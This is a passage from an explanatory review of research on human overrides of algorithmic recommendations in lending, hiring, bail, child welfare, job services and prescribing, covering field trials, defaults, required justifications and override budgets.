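Reviewers can also depart from an algorithm by changing a loan's interest rate. *Second Opinions* (2026) compares borrowers on the American platform LendingClub who had identical recorded credit profiles. After an AI set their interest rates, people reviewed only some of the loans. The reviews led to higher rates, and the increases predicted who would default. The study attributes most of this pattern to reviewers recognising risk that the AI had missed, although a higher rate can itself push a borrower into default. It also finds that reviewers may have raised some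 rates out of caution, which would overcharge safe borrowers.

### Changing the inputs instead of the decision

Loan officers can have plenty of influence even when a bank forbids overrides, because they often enter the data. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, 2020) studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications at a bank that computed its ratings only from hard information, such as income and debts. The officers' pay depended on the volume of loans, and they manipulated the ratings extensively.

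An earlier version of the paper, from 2013, describes how officers ran the same application through the system several times until it cleared the cutoff. For example, an officer whose customer scores 48 when the cutoff is 50 might enter a slightly higher income and get 51. When the cutoff changed, the repeated attempts clustered around a different score. Berg and colleagues found that loans with more attempts were more likely to default, so the officers were not just correcting typing errors. These changes would not be recorded as overrides, and neither would those made by the pretrial officer who would "play with" a defendant's answers.

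Officers may also keep a rating too favourable after making the loan. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, examined a commercial bank that regularly moved officers to new borrowers. Officers tended not to report bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. When they expected a colleague to take over the account, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because they would look worse if their successor found the problem first.

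Pay can directly change a loan officer's standards. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) analyses a corporate experiment in which a lender switched officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. The officers approved 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

Giving officers responsibility can also make their judgement more useful. Many Chinese banks delegated lending authority to individual officers in 2002 and 2003. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found that the banks' internal ratings predicted loan outcomes better after this change.

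### Automated and human underwriting

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting in a randomised experiment at a large American car lender. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the loans people underwrote. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier or more complex, people's results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

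This seems to conflict with the slider experiment, in which people did best with the customers who were hardest to assess. But a case can be hard either because the model has too little information or because there is a lot to combine. Suppliers helped with obscure firms that the model had little information on. The car lender's underwriters struggled with complex loans, as the Chinese officers did with borrowers who had several debts. That suggests sending officers the cases with missing information and leaving the complicated ones to the model. The car experiment compared two separate processes, though, so it did not test overrides. Its human underwriters were also bidding against other lenders for the customer, which gave them a reason to offer loans too cheaply.

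#### Racial gaps

Automation may also make lending less discriminatory. A presentation of *Rise of the Machines* cites three papers from 2019 and 2020 as evidence, by Fuster and others, Bartlett and others, and D'Acunto and others. But replacing the whole human process is a bigger change than banning overrides. A score can also produce a racial gap on its own. The OCC warned in 1997 that some scoring models used characteristics that might disadvantage a protected group.

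A lender that records both the recommendation and the decision can work out how much of a racial gap in approvals comes from the score and how much from overrides. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 600 of 1,000 Black applicants pass the cutoff. Officers approve everyone who passes, along with 20% of the white applicants who fail and 10% of the Black applicants who fail, so the approval rates are 76% and 64%. The score accounts for 10 points of the 12-point gap and overrides for 2, so banning overrides would remove only a sixth of it. If officers instead approved 20% of those who failed in both groups, the gap would be 8 points, smaller than the 10-point gap under the score alone.

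### Hiring against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could still hire an applicant with a worse result over one with a better result. An early version of the paper, which covers 131 locations, reports that workers stayed about 15% longer once the firms began testing.

Hoffman and colleagues could not see what managers knew about each applicant, so they looked at how often managers made exceptions. If managers made exceptions because they had useful private information, the best-informed managers should have made more of them and hired better workers. Instead, among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Data on output per hour from some of the firms showed no sign that managers were choosing faster workers who would stay for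 less time.

NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) reports that test scores identify lasting workers better than managers' discretion does. That may be true on average but not for every manager. Suppose that workers the test recommends stay for 12 months. One manager makes 10 exceptions in 100 hires, and those 10 workers stay for 15 months. Another makes 40 exceptions in 100 hires, and those 40 workers stay for 10 months. Hires stay an average of 12.3 months under the first manager and 11.2 under the second, so more exceptions go with shorter stays. Yet banning exceptions would lower the first manager's average to 12 months.

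The inference can also fail because managers do not always choose to make exceptions. If the best-scoring applicants turn down a job with unpleasant hours, the manager has to hire people with lower scores, and all of them may leave early because of the hours. The manager would then appear to have overruled the test and chosen badly. Comparing managers with similar applicants does not solve this, because the jobs they are filling differ.

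Frequent overrides don't necessarily indicate poor judgement in other settings. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, the better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so counting overrides would not have told them apart.

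## What changes when decision-makers are shown the score?

Several institutions have run trials in which staff see an algorithm's score in some cases, chosen at random, but not in others. Bail judges who saw the score made decisions slightly more in line with its recommendations, but there was no detectable benefit in the one county that has reported final results. In two child welfare trials, children did better when staff saw the score.

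Decision-makers sometimes agree with the algorithm even when they can't see its score, so any extra agreement when they can see it is deference. Selective labels don't affect this comparison, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. But it gives only a net figure, because if some people react against the score, their decisions cancel out part of the deference.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how seeing a risk score affects a judge's decisions. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money. According to *Experimental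 Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases, so whether the judge saw it was essentially random.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table gives rates calculated from their counts.

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
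|---|---|---|
| Judge disagreed with the PSA | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Disagreed when it recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Disagreed when it recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). If the county had shown it in every case, it would have recorded agreement of about 75% without knowing that the judge would have agreed in about 70% of cases anyway. Assuming that seeing the PSA never led the judge to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have followed, it brought the judge into agreement in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

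Showing the judge the tool's output hardly changed the overall use of cash bail, but it did change who got it. The judge set cash bail more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it did not.

This re-ranking did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate at predicting missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it did not, and the judge did not get clearly better at choosing which recommendations to override in either group.

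The tool would probably have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. Its error rate for new violent arrests was significantly higher than the judge's. For that outcome, the judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary cash bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent crime. For missed court dates, an unnecessary order had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as the missed date. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried relative weights for the two errors from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

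Some of this reflects the tool's cutoff. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so on that measure almost any extra cash bail order counts as an error. The same ranking might have done better with a cutoff that recommended cash bail less often. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, but their algorithm released as many people as the judges did, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

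#### The final results

The county's final results also show no benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports modest changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the court could see the PSA and 58% when it could not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

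When the court could see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score, 28% of people were accused of a new crime, compared with 27% when it could not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Showing the score also did not significantly change violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Or bail may have deterred almost nobody, since they estimate that the judge's decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

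If the second explanation is right, even a far more accurate score could have achieved little, because the choice between a signature bond and cash bail has little effect on misconduct. Among 100 people who scored 5, displaying the PSA moved about 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail deterred 5% of those 13 from misconduct, the change would have prevented less than one case.

#### One judge, half the cases

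*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that the interim data cover a single judge. Another judge might have paid the PSA more attention, or none. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could also see the PSA when the judge could, so some of the effect may have come from their arguments. The analysis assumes that displaying the score affected defendants only through the judge's decision, but a lawyer might have told a defendant about it.

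Raji and Liu also argue that showing a score in only half of cases may change how a judge uses it. People like to decide consistently, so a judge may ignore information that is often missing. Suppose a judge takes the score seriously only if it appears in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in 50% will find no deference, but the judge will start deferring once the court shows it every time. A judge may also learn from the displayed scores what the tool treats as risky and apply that to the other cases. Agreement with the tool would then rise in both groups, and the trial would understate the tool's influence.

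A judge may also become less responsive after seeing too many high-risk warnings or too many mistakes, so the cutoff designers choose could affect how much the judge defers to the score. A study with more than one judge could address this by varying the share of cases in which each judge sees the score.

### Harsher judges in Utah

In a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, judges decided from documents without a hearing. They had the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and any criminal history they chose to look up. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests.

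These judges disagreed with the tool's recommendation in 57.7% of cases when they could not see it and in 51.7% when they could. They were much harsher than the tool. Even when they could see its recommendation, they set cash bail for about 72% of the people the tool would have released without cash bail.

Displaying the score raised agreement by 6.0 points, almost the same as in Dane County, but here it made judges more lenient overall. The share of people for whom they required no cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether displaying a score makes a court harsher or more lenient depends on how severe its judges already were relative to the tool.

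It is less clear whether the change was an improvement. Imai and colleagues argue that this depends on what each person would do under either decision, and they describe four types of defendant:

| Type | New arrest if released without cash bail? | New arrest if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary risk score predicts only the middle column, so it treats preventable and hopeless defendants alike. No one can observe a defendant's type directly, but Imai and colleagues had nearly everything the judges saw, including the officers' accounts, and used it to compare similar people who received different decisions. They then weighed the results under many assumptions about how harmful new crimes and cash bail are. The more harmful cash bail is assumed to be, the stronger the evidence for showing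 judges the PSA. Under some other assumptions, the answer is ambiguous.

### Child protection in Colorado

The strongest evidence that showing a score can help comes from the February 2026 version of Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?*, which describes a trial in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden whenever someone reported them. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 reports.

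Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. One member read out the allegation while others looked up the family's records and took notes. If the family was in the display group, someone could open the tool and see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care within two years. The risk was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. Workers did not have to use the tool, but their notes include a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

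The teams investigated about 30% of reports, and seeing the scores did not change the overall rate. But children in the display group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills combined six hospital measures, including injuries, urgent admissions and preventable emergency visits, into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations.

Hospital records are a better test than the outcomes available in Allegheny County because they don't depend on the child welfare agency's decisions. They also cover children the county never investigated, which avoids the problem of selective labels.

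The result is still fragile. The fall in the index has a standard error of 0.025, so it is only just statistically significant. If the true effect were exactly 0.05, a trial this size would detect it only about half the time. Estimates that barely reach significance also tend to be too large. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. In a test they had not planned, they also found that 60% fewer children were in the worst 1% of the index.

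#### Better decisions without following the score

When shown the score, workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so they must have used something besides the score.

Grimon and Mills think the tool changed what the teams paid attention to. The tool summarises a family's past contact with the authorities, which workers could already look up, but it does not use the new allegation. Suppose two families have equally long histories and both score 17, but one new report repeats an old complaint and the other describes a violent new partner in the home. The score doesn't reflect this difference, but a team that spends less time piecing together the history has more time to ask what has changed.

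The teams' notes support this explanation. A text analysis found that access to the tool changed the discussions, apparently drawing more attention to family structure and recent changes in circumstances. The gains were also concentrated in complicated reports, including those where workers said they were unsure. This evidence is suggestive, because the trial varied access to the score, not what the teams discussed.

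Workers may also have thought about which children an investigation would help. A family can be at high risk but already have all the support the county can offer. As with the Swedish jobseekers, the people with the greatest need don't always benefit most.

#### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated bounds on what would have happened if it had. They also tested whether a mandatory investigation threshold would have helped. Workers with the tool probably did better than either alternative at protecting children and at avoiding unequal treatment.

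However, an algorithm alone is a weak benchmark here. State law requires an investigation when someone makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. It also rules out an investigation when the alleged conduct would not count as abuse or neglect, however high the score. A tool that has no data on the allegation will get both kinds of case wrong. Workers might have a smaller advantage over an algorithm combined with a few legal rules.

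### Other evidence from child welfare

A trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, also found benefits, but staff there responded more directly to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them, but their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

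Later reports are a less independent measure than hospital records. They could fall because a child in foster care is safer, but they could also fall even if the placement did the child little good, because the child no longer lives with the parents whom neighbours or teachers might have reported.

Douglas County, Colorado, ran a smaller trial with a similar tool and similar teams. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports, some with the score and some without. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to disregard those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they often explained it away by saying the tool relied too much on the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high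 score led workers to change their decision.

That does not rule out the explanation from the larger Colorado trial. If a score directs a team's attention before the team has reached a view, the team has no decision to change yet. But Eiermann and colleagues say the full Douglas County trial found only modest effects, so it gives that explanation little support. Grimon and Mills note that the pandemic disrupted the trial and that it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. The comparison was also blurred because each new report about a family could fall into a different group, and a family whose score was hidden at first could have it shown later.

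In another county in the western United States, a comparison arose by accident because the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared the two using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams took up fewer low-risk reports and sent more of those they did take up to a less intrusive type of assessment. They did not change how often they took up higher-risk reports. This was not a randomised trial, and Haim and Vaithianathan assume that nothing else changed differently between mornings and afternoons. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the larger Colorado trial.

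### A prediction that sent help to the wrong people

Staff can believe a prediction and still respond in a way its designers did not want. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg from October 2013 to February 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each jobseeker would be unemployed. The employment service showed caseworkers the prediction for a random half of their clients, hoping the caseworkers would give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment.

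Caseworkers first recorded their own forecasts of how long clients would stay unemployed. These averaged about 140 days, and the algorithm's averaged about 155. Caseworkers revised their beliefs after seeing the algorithm's prediction, but then put more effort into clients it predicted would find work quickly. These clients were more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they left unemployment sooner, without taking lower-paid jobs.

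One possible reason is that caseworkers concentrate on easy cases to improve their results. Arni and Körtner could test this because they knew what the caseworkers had expected. When the prediction was hidden, caseworkers did not put more effort into clients they expected to find work soon, so seeing the prediction must have had an effect beyond that of their own expectations.

Arni and Körtner suggest that the prediction gave supervisors a standard for judging caseworkers. If the algorithm predicts 90 days and the client is still unemployed after 150, the caseworker may seem to have done poorly. If it predicts 300 days and the client takes 360, the delay is easier to blame on a difficult case. Caseworkers therefore had most to gain from extra effort when the predicted duration was short and looked achievable. The effect was largest when caseworkers had also expected a short spell, which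 fits this explanation. But the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see, so it cannot confirm that fear of blame was the cause.

Some judges in Virginia said that a low risk score protected them from blame for leniency, whereas a favourable prediction may have exposed caseworkers in Fribourg to blame. The Fribourg system gave no recommendation, so caseworkers had nothing to override. The experiment would have counted as a success if judged only by whether caseworkers believed the predictions.

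### Two scores for the same applicant

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports an experiment at a selective American university that tested whether the particular score matters once staff are used to seeing one. The experiment covered 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different historical data. For each applicant, they randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers, on a scale from 1 to 10.

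The two models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. On average, showing decision-makers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the scores were far apart.

Each applicant got a score that the university could reasonably have used anyway, so the design avoids the unfairness of deliberately lowering some applicants' scores. It also doesn't require people to agree on what makes a good admissions decision, which would be difficult.

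The result makes arbitrary differences between models less worrying, but it also suggests that the scores added little to the final decisions. If officers decide the same way whether an applicant has a 6 or a 9, a more accurate model will not help them decide better. They may still have used the scores to choose which files to read first, as was partly intended. The scores also predicted the university's own admissions decisions, so an officer who had read the whole file had little reason to consult a prediction of what the university would decide.

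Every officer saw a score, so the experiment does not show what would happen without one. Having a score might affect how officers work, even if its exact value does not.

### Why child welfare and not bail?

The trials measured different things, so their results are only roughly comparable.

| Trial | Size | Change in decisions | Change in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | 1,891 cases (interim) | Agreement up 5.6 points | None detected |
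| Utah, bail | 9,855 cases | Agreement up 6.0 points | Value depends on the costs assumed |
| Colorado, child welfare | 4,681 children | Same number of investigations, better targeted | Injury admissions down 21% |
| Northampton, child welfare | 4,752 referrals | More services and placements at highest risk | Fewer later reports |
| Fribourg, job centres | 3,183 jobseekers | More effort for people with good prospects | Those people left unemployment sooner |
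| University admissions | 19,545 applications | No meaningful response to a higher score | Not measured |

Private information alone cannot explain the difference between bail and child welfare, because decision-makers in both settings had some. Colorado's child welfare workers knew about the new allegation, which their tool ignored. In the bail cases, Utah's judges had the police account of the arrest, and Dane County's judge had information from a hearing.

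The information behind the score probably matters more. The PSA condenses nine facts about age and criminal history, all listed on its printout, so a judge can read them quickly. The Colorado tool draws on several hundred facts, scattered across years of records about everyone in a household, so it could save a team much more work. The Colorado tool also seems better at separating high-risk cases from low-risk ones. When one child in a random pair later entered foster care, the tool had given that child the higher score about 76% of the time. In Dane County, actual rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across the PSA's scores.

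No trial has compared teams with individuals using the same tool, so it is unclear whether team discussion helps. It may, because several people can question a score and compare it with what they know, but Douglas County's teams worked in much the same way and rarely changed their minds.

The decisions also differ in what they can achieve. A child welfare investigation can lead to services or remove a child from danger, so sending investigators to the right families can prevent harm. If cash bail changes the behaviour of only one defendant in twenty, choosing the right defendants for it will prevent little harm.

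The Dane County trial could easily have missed a small benefit. With about 945 people in each group and a rearrest rate of 27%, the standard error of the difference between the groups' rearrest rates is about 2 percentage points. Showing the PSA changed roughly 6% of decisions. Even if one in five of those changes had prevented a new arrest, the rearrest rate would have fallen by only about 1 point, too little to detect in the interim sample.

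## Do defaults, written reasons and supervisor approval reduce overrides?

Institutions can make overriding harder, for example by requiring a written reason, a supervisor's approval or a phone call, or they can make the recommendation the default. These measures usually reduce overrides, but it is much less clear whether the overrides they prevent are the mistaken ones.

### Kentucky's default of release

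Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes section *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall order" a low-risk defendant's release on a promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. Moderate-risk defendants get the same terms, but the court must also consider conditions such as GPS monitoring, drug testing or closer supervision. The section sets no such rule for high-risk defendants.

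Despite the word "shall", judges could easily depart from this default. Albright explains that they usually set bail in a phone call of a few minutes with a pretrial officer, and could override the recommendation by saying something as short as "flight risk". That reason also fits the statute, which makes release depend on how risky the court thinks the defendant is and doesn't mention a score. In some drug cases, though, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* (2011) required a judge who refused release to give the reasons in a written order.

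The default was much more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate risk level, but judges had been setting no money bail in only about a third. Albright calculates that to match what judges were already doing, the recommendation would have had to apply to scores below 4, not below 14.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most places introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk levels, and the formula stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013. Albright used about 131,000 cases from that period. Under the bill, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the mix of cases stable.

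After the law took effect, judges set no money bail about 15 percentage points (about 50%) more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

But some of it may have come from the score, because the law also required the phone call to include the risk level. Albright therefore looked closely at defendants with scores of 13 or 14, on either side of the cutoff.

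| Extra chance of no money bail just below the cutoff | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| After the law | 12.7 |
| Before the law | 6.5 |
| Difference | 6.2 |

The gap existed before the law because people just below the cutoff were labelled "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have a past felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so subtracting the earlier gap leaves the effect of the recommendation, plus any effect of judges hearing the label more often.

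To estimate that second part, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing it changed the chance of no money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases. New use of the label could then explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points are a 30–40% increase over the 16% of defendants just above the cutoff who got no money bail.

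This calculation assumes that judges who had not been using the labels responded to them in the same way as those who had. The estimate for the period before the law is also imprecise, since it covers less than three months.

#### Why would a recommendation matter to someone who knows the score?

Albright's explanation is liability. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, the judge may take the blame. If the judge followed a recommendation, some of the blame goes to the legislature. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when:

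(chance of misconduct without money bail) × (cost to the judge of misconduct) > (chance that money bail leads to detention) × (cost to the judge of detention)

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and a judge receives 1 unit of blame for a detention and 4 for misconduct after a lenient decision. To minimise blame, the judge will set money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 12.5%. If the recommendation reduces the blame for misconduct from 4 to 2.5, the cutoff rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now avoids money bail, although the judge's estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

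New information is a weaker explanation. Albright tested it on people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, so judges learned nothing new from the label "low risk". The share of this group for whom judges set no money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The effort of overriding is also unlikely to explain much when an override takes only a few words. But the results do not rule out that judges became more lenient simply because the legislature told them to, whatever they thought about blame. The direct evidence for the liability explanation is anecdotal. For example, Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

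Judges also kept overriding the default. The median Kentucky judge did so for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants, releasing only 37% without money bail (American Constitution Society, 2018). The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial, with or without paying, rose only from 63% to 67%. Many of the people the law spared from money bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

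### Friction in one direction

Kentucky required a reason for harsh overrides, and Allegheny County required one for lenient overrides of its default to investigate. Sweden's employment service had different rules for different kinds of override. According to Rambjer, its algorithm in 2022 could recommend independent search, job search assistance from a private provider, or intensive support such as vocational training.

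| Change to the recommendation | What the caseworker needed |
|---|---|
| Into job search assistance | Approval from a committee |
| Out of job search assistance | A recorded reason |
| Between independent search and intensive support | Nothing |

The service used the algorithm mainly to decide who was eligible for job search assistance, so it controlled that decision most tightly. When caseworkers overrode the algorithm, they could type a reason or choose one of eight preset categories. They typed a reason for 86% of the 3,161 recorded overrides. These typed reasons explain an override much more fully than a Kentucky judge's "flight risk" does.

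Rules like these make it hard to compare override rates in different directions. Suppose caseworkers disagree with 100 recommendations to stay out of a programme and 100 recommendations to join it. They override 30 of the first group, where an override needs a committee's approval, and 90 of the second, where it needs only a reason. From the log, the algorithm will appear to recommend the programme too often, even though the caseworkers disagreed with both kinds of recommendation equally often.

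The rules can also affect how researchers count overrides. Rambjer had to infer caseworkers' decisions, and treats a recommendation for job search assistance as followed unless the caseworker recorded a reason for departing from it. A caseworker who ignored the recommendation without recording a reason would count as having followed it. Caseworkers could also update a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again, which might change the recommendation without any override.

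### Hard stops on prescriptions

A hard stop blocks an order instead of just warning about it. In 2006, researchers in Philadelphia randomly assigned clinicians to either a nearly hard stop or their hospitals' usual practice. The stop appeared when clinicians tried to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously increase warfarin's effect. To continue, they usually had to call the pharmacy.

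Penn Medicine reports that 342 prescriptions triggered alerts. Clinicians gave the "desired response" (not reordering the drug within ten minutes) to 57.2% of alerts with the hard stop and 13.5% of those without it. But the hospital's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, though none of them came to harm.

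If half the alerts were in the hard-stop group, the stop changed about 75 decisions, and roughly one in 19 of those changes delayed treatment that a patient needed. This is only a rough guide to how many correct overrides the stop prevented, because the desired response measures whether clinicians followed the alert, so a clinician who gave up on a combination the patient needed would count as a success.

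*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, calls the delays clinically important and warns designers to watch for such effects. It also finds that only interruptive alerts have support from randomised trials, so replacing them with messages that clinicians can ignore isn't a simple solution.

Friction does not always produce a low override rate either, as the hospital that required a pharmacist's password found.

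### Reasons that colleagues can read

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that the drugs do not help. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a pilot trial in which software displayed the relevant guideline and asked the doctor to justify the prescription. The justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor left it blank, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything.

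The software did not show the alert for patients with chronic conditions that the guidelines exempted, such as heart failure. This removed some of the cases where an override was most likely to be right.

*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that the pilot found no clear effect (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29), though the result doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction. In a larger follow-up trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the intervention than without it (interval 2.9 to 9.1).

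The effort of typing may explain little of the effect. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for the larger trial, says that asking for a justification also signals that an authority disapproves of the prescription, which may change the doctor's mind about what is best. The threat of an embarrassing entry in the record adds social pressure. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* similarly finds more consistent reductions from accountability and performance feedback than from digital tools alone.

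These results show that requiring doctors to give a reason can prevent overrides that count as mistakes under the guideline. They provide little evidence about correct overrides, because the outcome measure classifies prescriptions by the guideline's standard. A doctor might also avoid the alert by recording a different diagnosis, much as loan officers changed an applicant's details to get a better rating.

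### Defaults that people accept and then drop

A default can make a recommendation easier to accept without making people follow it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The software ticked the recommended drug order in advance, but doctors still overrode more than half of the alerts, often because they wanted to repeat the blood pressure measurement or talk to the patient first.

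When doctors placed the order ticked by default, they signed it only about a third of the time. If a hospital counted 30 placed orders per 100 alerts as adherence, only about 10 of them would have become prescriptions. The default made it easy to start an order, but doctors still had to decide whether to sign it.

### Letting people adjust the algorithm

Making overrides easier can sometimes keep people closer to the algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. People were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and their forecasts were better as a result. How much they could change the forecasts made little difference, which suggests people wanted some control rather than a lot of it.

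Suppose the algorithm's forecasts are off by 10 points on average, people's own forecasts by 16, and algorithmic forecasts that people have adjusted by 11. If the rules forbid adjustments and 60 of 100 people reject the algorithm, the average error is 13.6 points. If the rules allow small adjustments and only 25 reject it, the average error is about 12.3. The adjustments make the algorithm's forecasts slightly worse, but the overall error falls because more people use the algorithm.

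The size of each adjustment is more informative here than the number of adjustments. An override rate that counts every adjustment would be misleading, because it could rise from 60% to 100% while the forecasts improve.

The experiment let people drop the algorithm entirely, which a judge or caseworker may not be able to do. But officials can ignore a score or change its inputs, so a strict rule may still lead them to avoid the algorithm in ways that the log doesn't record. Letting people adjust the algorithm's output also doesn't always keep them close to it, and the slider that Costello and colleagues gave to suppliers had the opposite effect.

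### A limited budget of overrides

An institution can also limit how many overrides each person makes. Virginia's guideline, for example, is that pretrial officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how an official should use a fixed number of overrides when cases arrive one at a time.

In their model, the standard rule gives a scarce resource, such as a housing place, to the household that is worst off. The official can override it when another household would benefit more. The best strategy is to override only if the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later:

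threshold = (expected value of future cases with the override saved) − (expected value of future cases with the override spent)

Suppose an official has two cases left and one override. In each case, there is a 50% chance that an override would achieve nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain 2 points of welfare and a 25% chance that it would gain 10. An override saved for the last case gains 3 points on average, so the official should use it in the first case only if it would gain 10. This strategy gains 4.75 points on average, compared with 4.5 from using the override in the first case where it would gain anything, and 6 with no limit on overrides.

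Multiplying every possible gain by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten, so the official would override the same cases. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of distributions of gains. The best way to use overrides depends on the shape of the distribution. Officials should save their overrides if a few cases offer enormous gains, and use them more steadily or earlier if the gains are all fairly similar.

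The model assumes that the official knows the gain from each override and never makes a harmful one. In the model, a budget can therefore only prevent good overrides, so the model cannot show that a budget improves decisions. If officials make mistakes, a budget might also prevent some bad overrides.

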